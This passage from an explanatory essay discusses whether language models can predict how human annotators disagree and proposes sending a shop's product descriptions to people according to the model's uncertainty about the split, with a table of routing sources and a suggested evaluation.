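Neither test means much if the clerks saw the model's suggestions before they answered. Their labels would then resemble the model's for the reason Schroeder and colleagues found, and the model would be more likely to pass.

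### Do models know how much people disagree?

A model could still be useful on a contested record if it correctly predicted how people's answers split. Khurana and colleagues want models to identify which records have several valid answers and to give each answer a probability that matches the share of people who hold it. They cite earlier evidence that models tend to settle on one view, partly because training rewards the majority's preference.

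The evidence from 2025 is mixed. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?*, Jingwei Ni and colleagues found that language models predicted disagreement poorly, and that scores based on majority labels could hide this weakness. Although training with verifiable rewards usually improves performance on other tasks, reasoning models trained this way did worse at predicting disagreement, perhaps because the training rewards a model for finding one correct answer.

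Nicole Meister and colleagues reported more encouraging results in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. Models described the spread of a group's opinions more accurately than they simulated it. So the shop should probably ask a model what percentage of customers would like a description, rather than ask it 100 times whether it likes the description and count the answers.

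Newer models may be better at both, but we can't tell from the 2026 results of Omar and colleagues, because they collected only one label per record from each model. They leave the comparison of whole distributions to future work.

The shop can check its own model by collecting several answers for each description in a sample, then comparing them with the model's predictions for each description as well as on average. Suppose 95% of customers like one description and 25% like another. A model that predicts 60% for both is right on average, but the shop couldn't use it to see which description to change.

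### Sending records by expected disagreement

Xu and Jurgens survey models that could help decide which records to send to people. Some predict the share of annotators who will choose each label, and others predict a single disagreement score. Sending people the records with the highest expected disagreement could waste their time. If the model already correctly predicts that customers are split 60 to 40, asking more of them will mostly confirm it.

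It is more useful to ask when the model is unsure what the split is. Take two descriptions that both have a score of 0.6:

- The model has learned from hundreds of answers about descriptions like the first one, and puts the share of customers who like it between 55% and 65%.
- The second is written as a dialogue, which the model has rarely seen. It considers 30% and 90% equally likely, and the average of those is also 60%.

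The shop should ask about the dialogue. The chance that seven or more of ten customers will like it is about 1% if the true share is 30% and about 99% if it is 90%. Ten answers will therefore nearly always show which share is correct, but they will add little to what the model knows about the other description.

The engineers could estimate this kind of uncertainty by training several models on different samples of the answers and comparing the shares they predict. This is similar to query by committee, except that the models' predictions would differ on what share of people like a description instead of whether it is good.

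The right source also depends on what is missing:

| What the shop doesn't know | Example | Where to send the record |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | Does the kettle hold 1.7 litres? | Someone who can check the box |
| What the record or question means | Does "good" mean clear or persuasive? | Whoever can supply the missing context |
| How customers are divided | Do they like the dialogue? | A random sample of customers |
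| Nothing important, because the model predicts the split well | Do they like the familiar description? | No one, apart from occasional checks |

The last row applies only if the shop just wants to know what people think. If the shop has promised customers a vote, as under Coyne's authority model, it has to ask them even if it can predict the result.

This design still needs testing against ordinary confidence-based routing. The shop could choose 300 descriptions at random and have 20 customers judge each one without seeing the model's answer. It could then use each routing rule to select 500 of those 6,000 answers and check which rule best predicted the rest.
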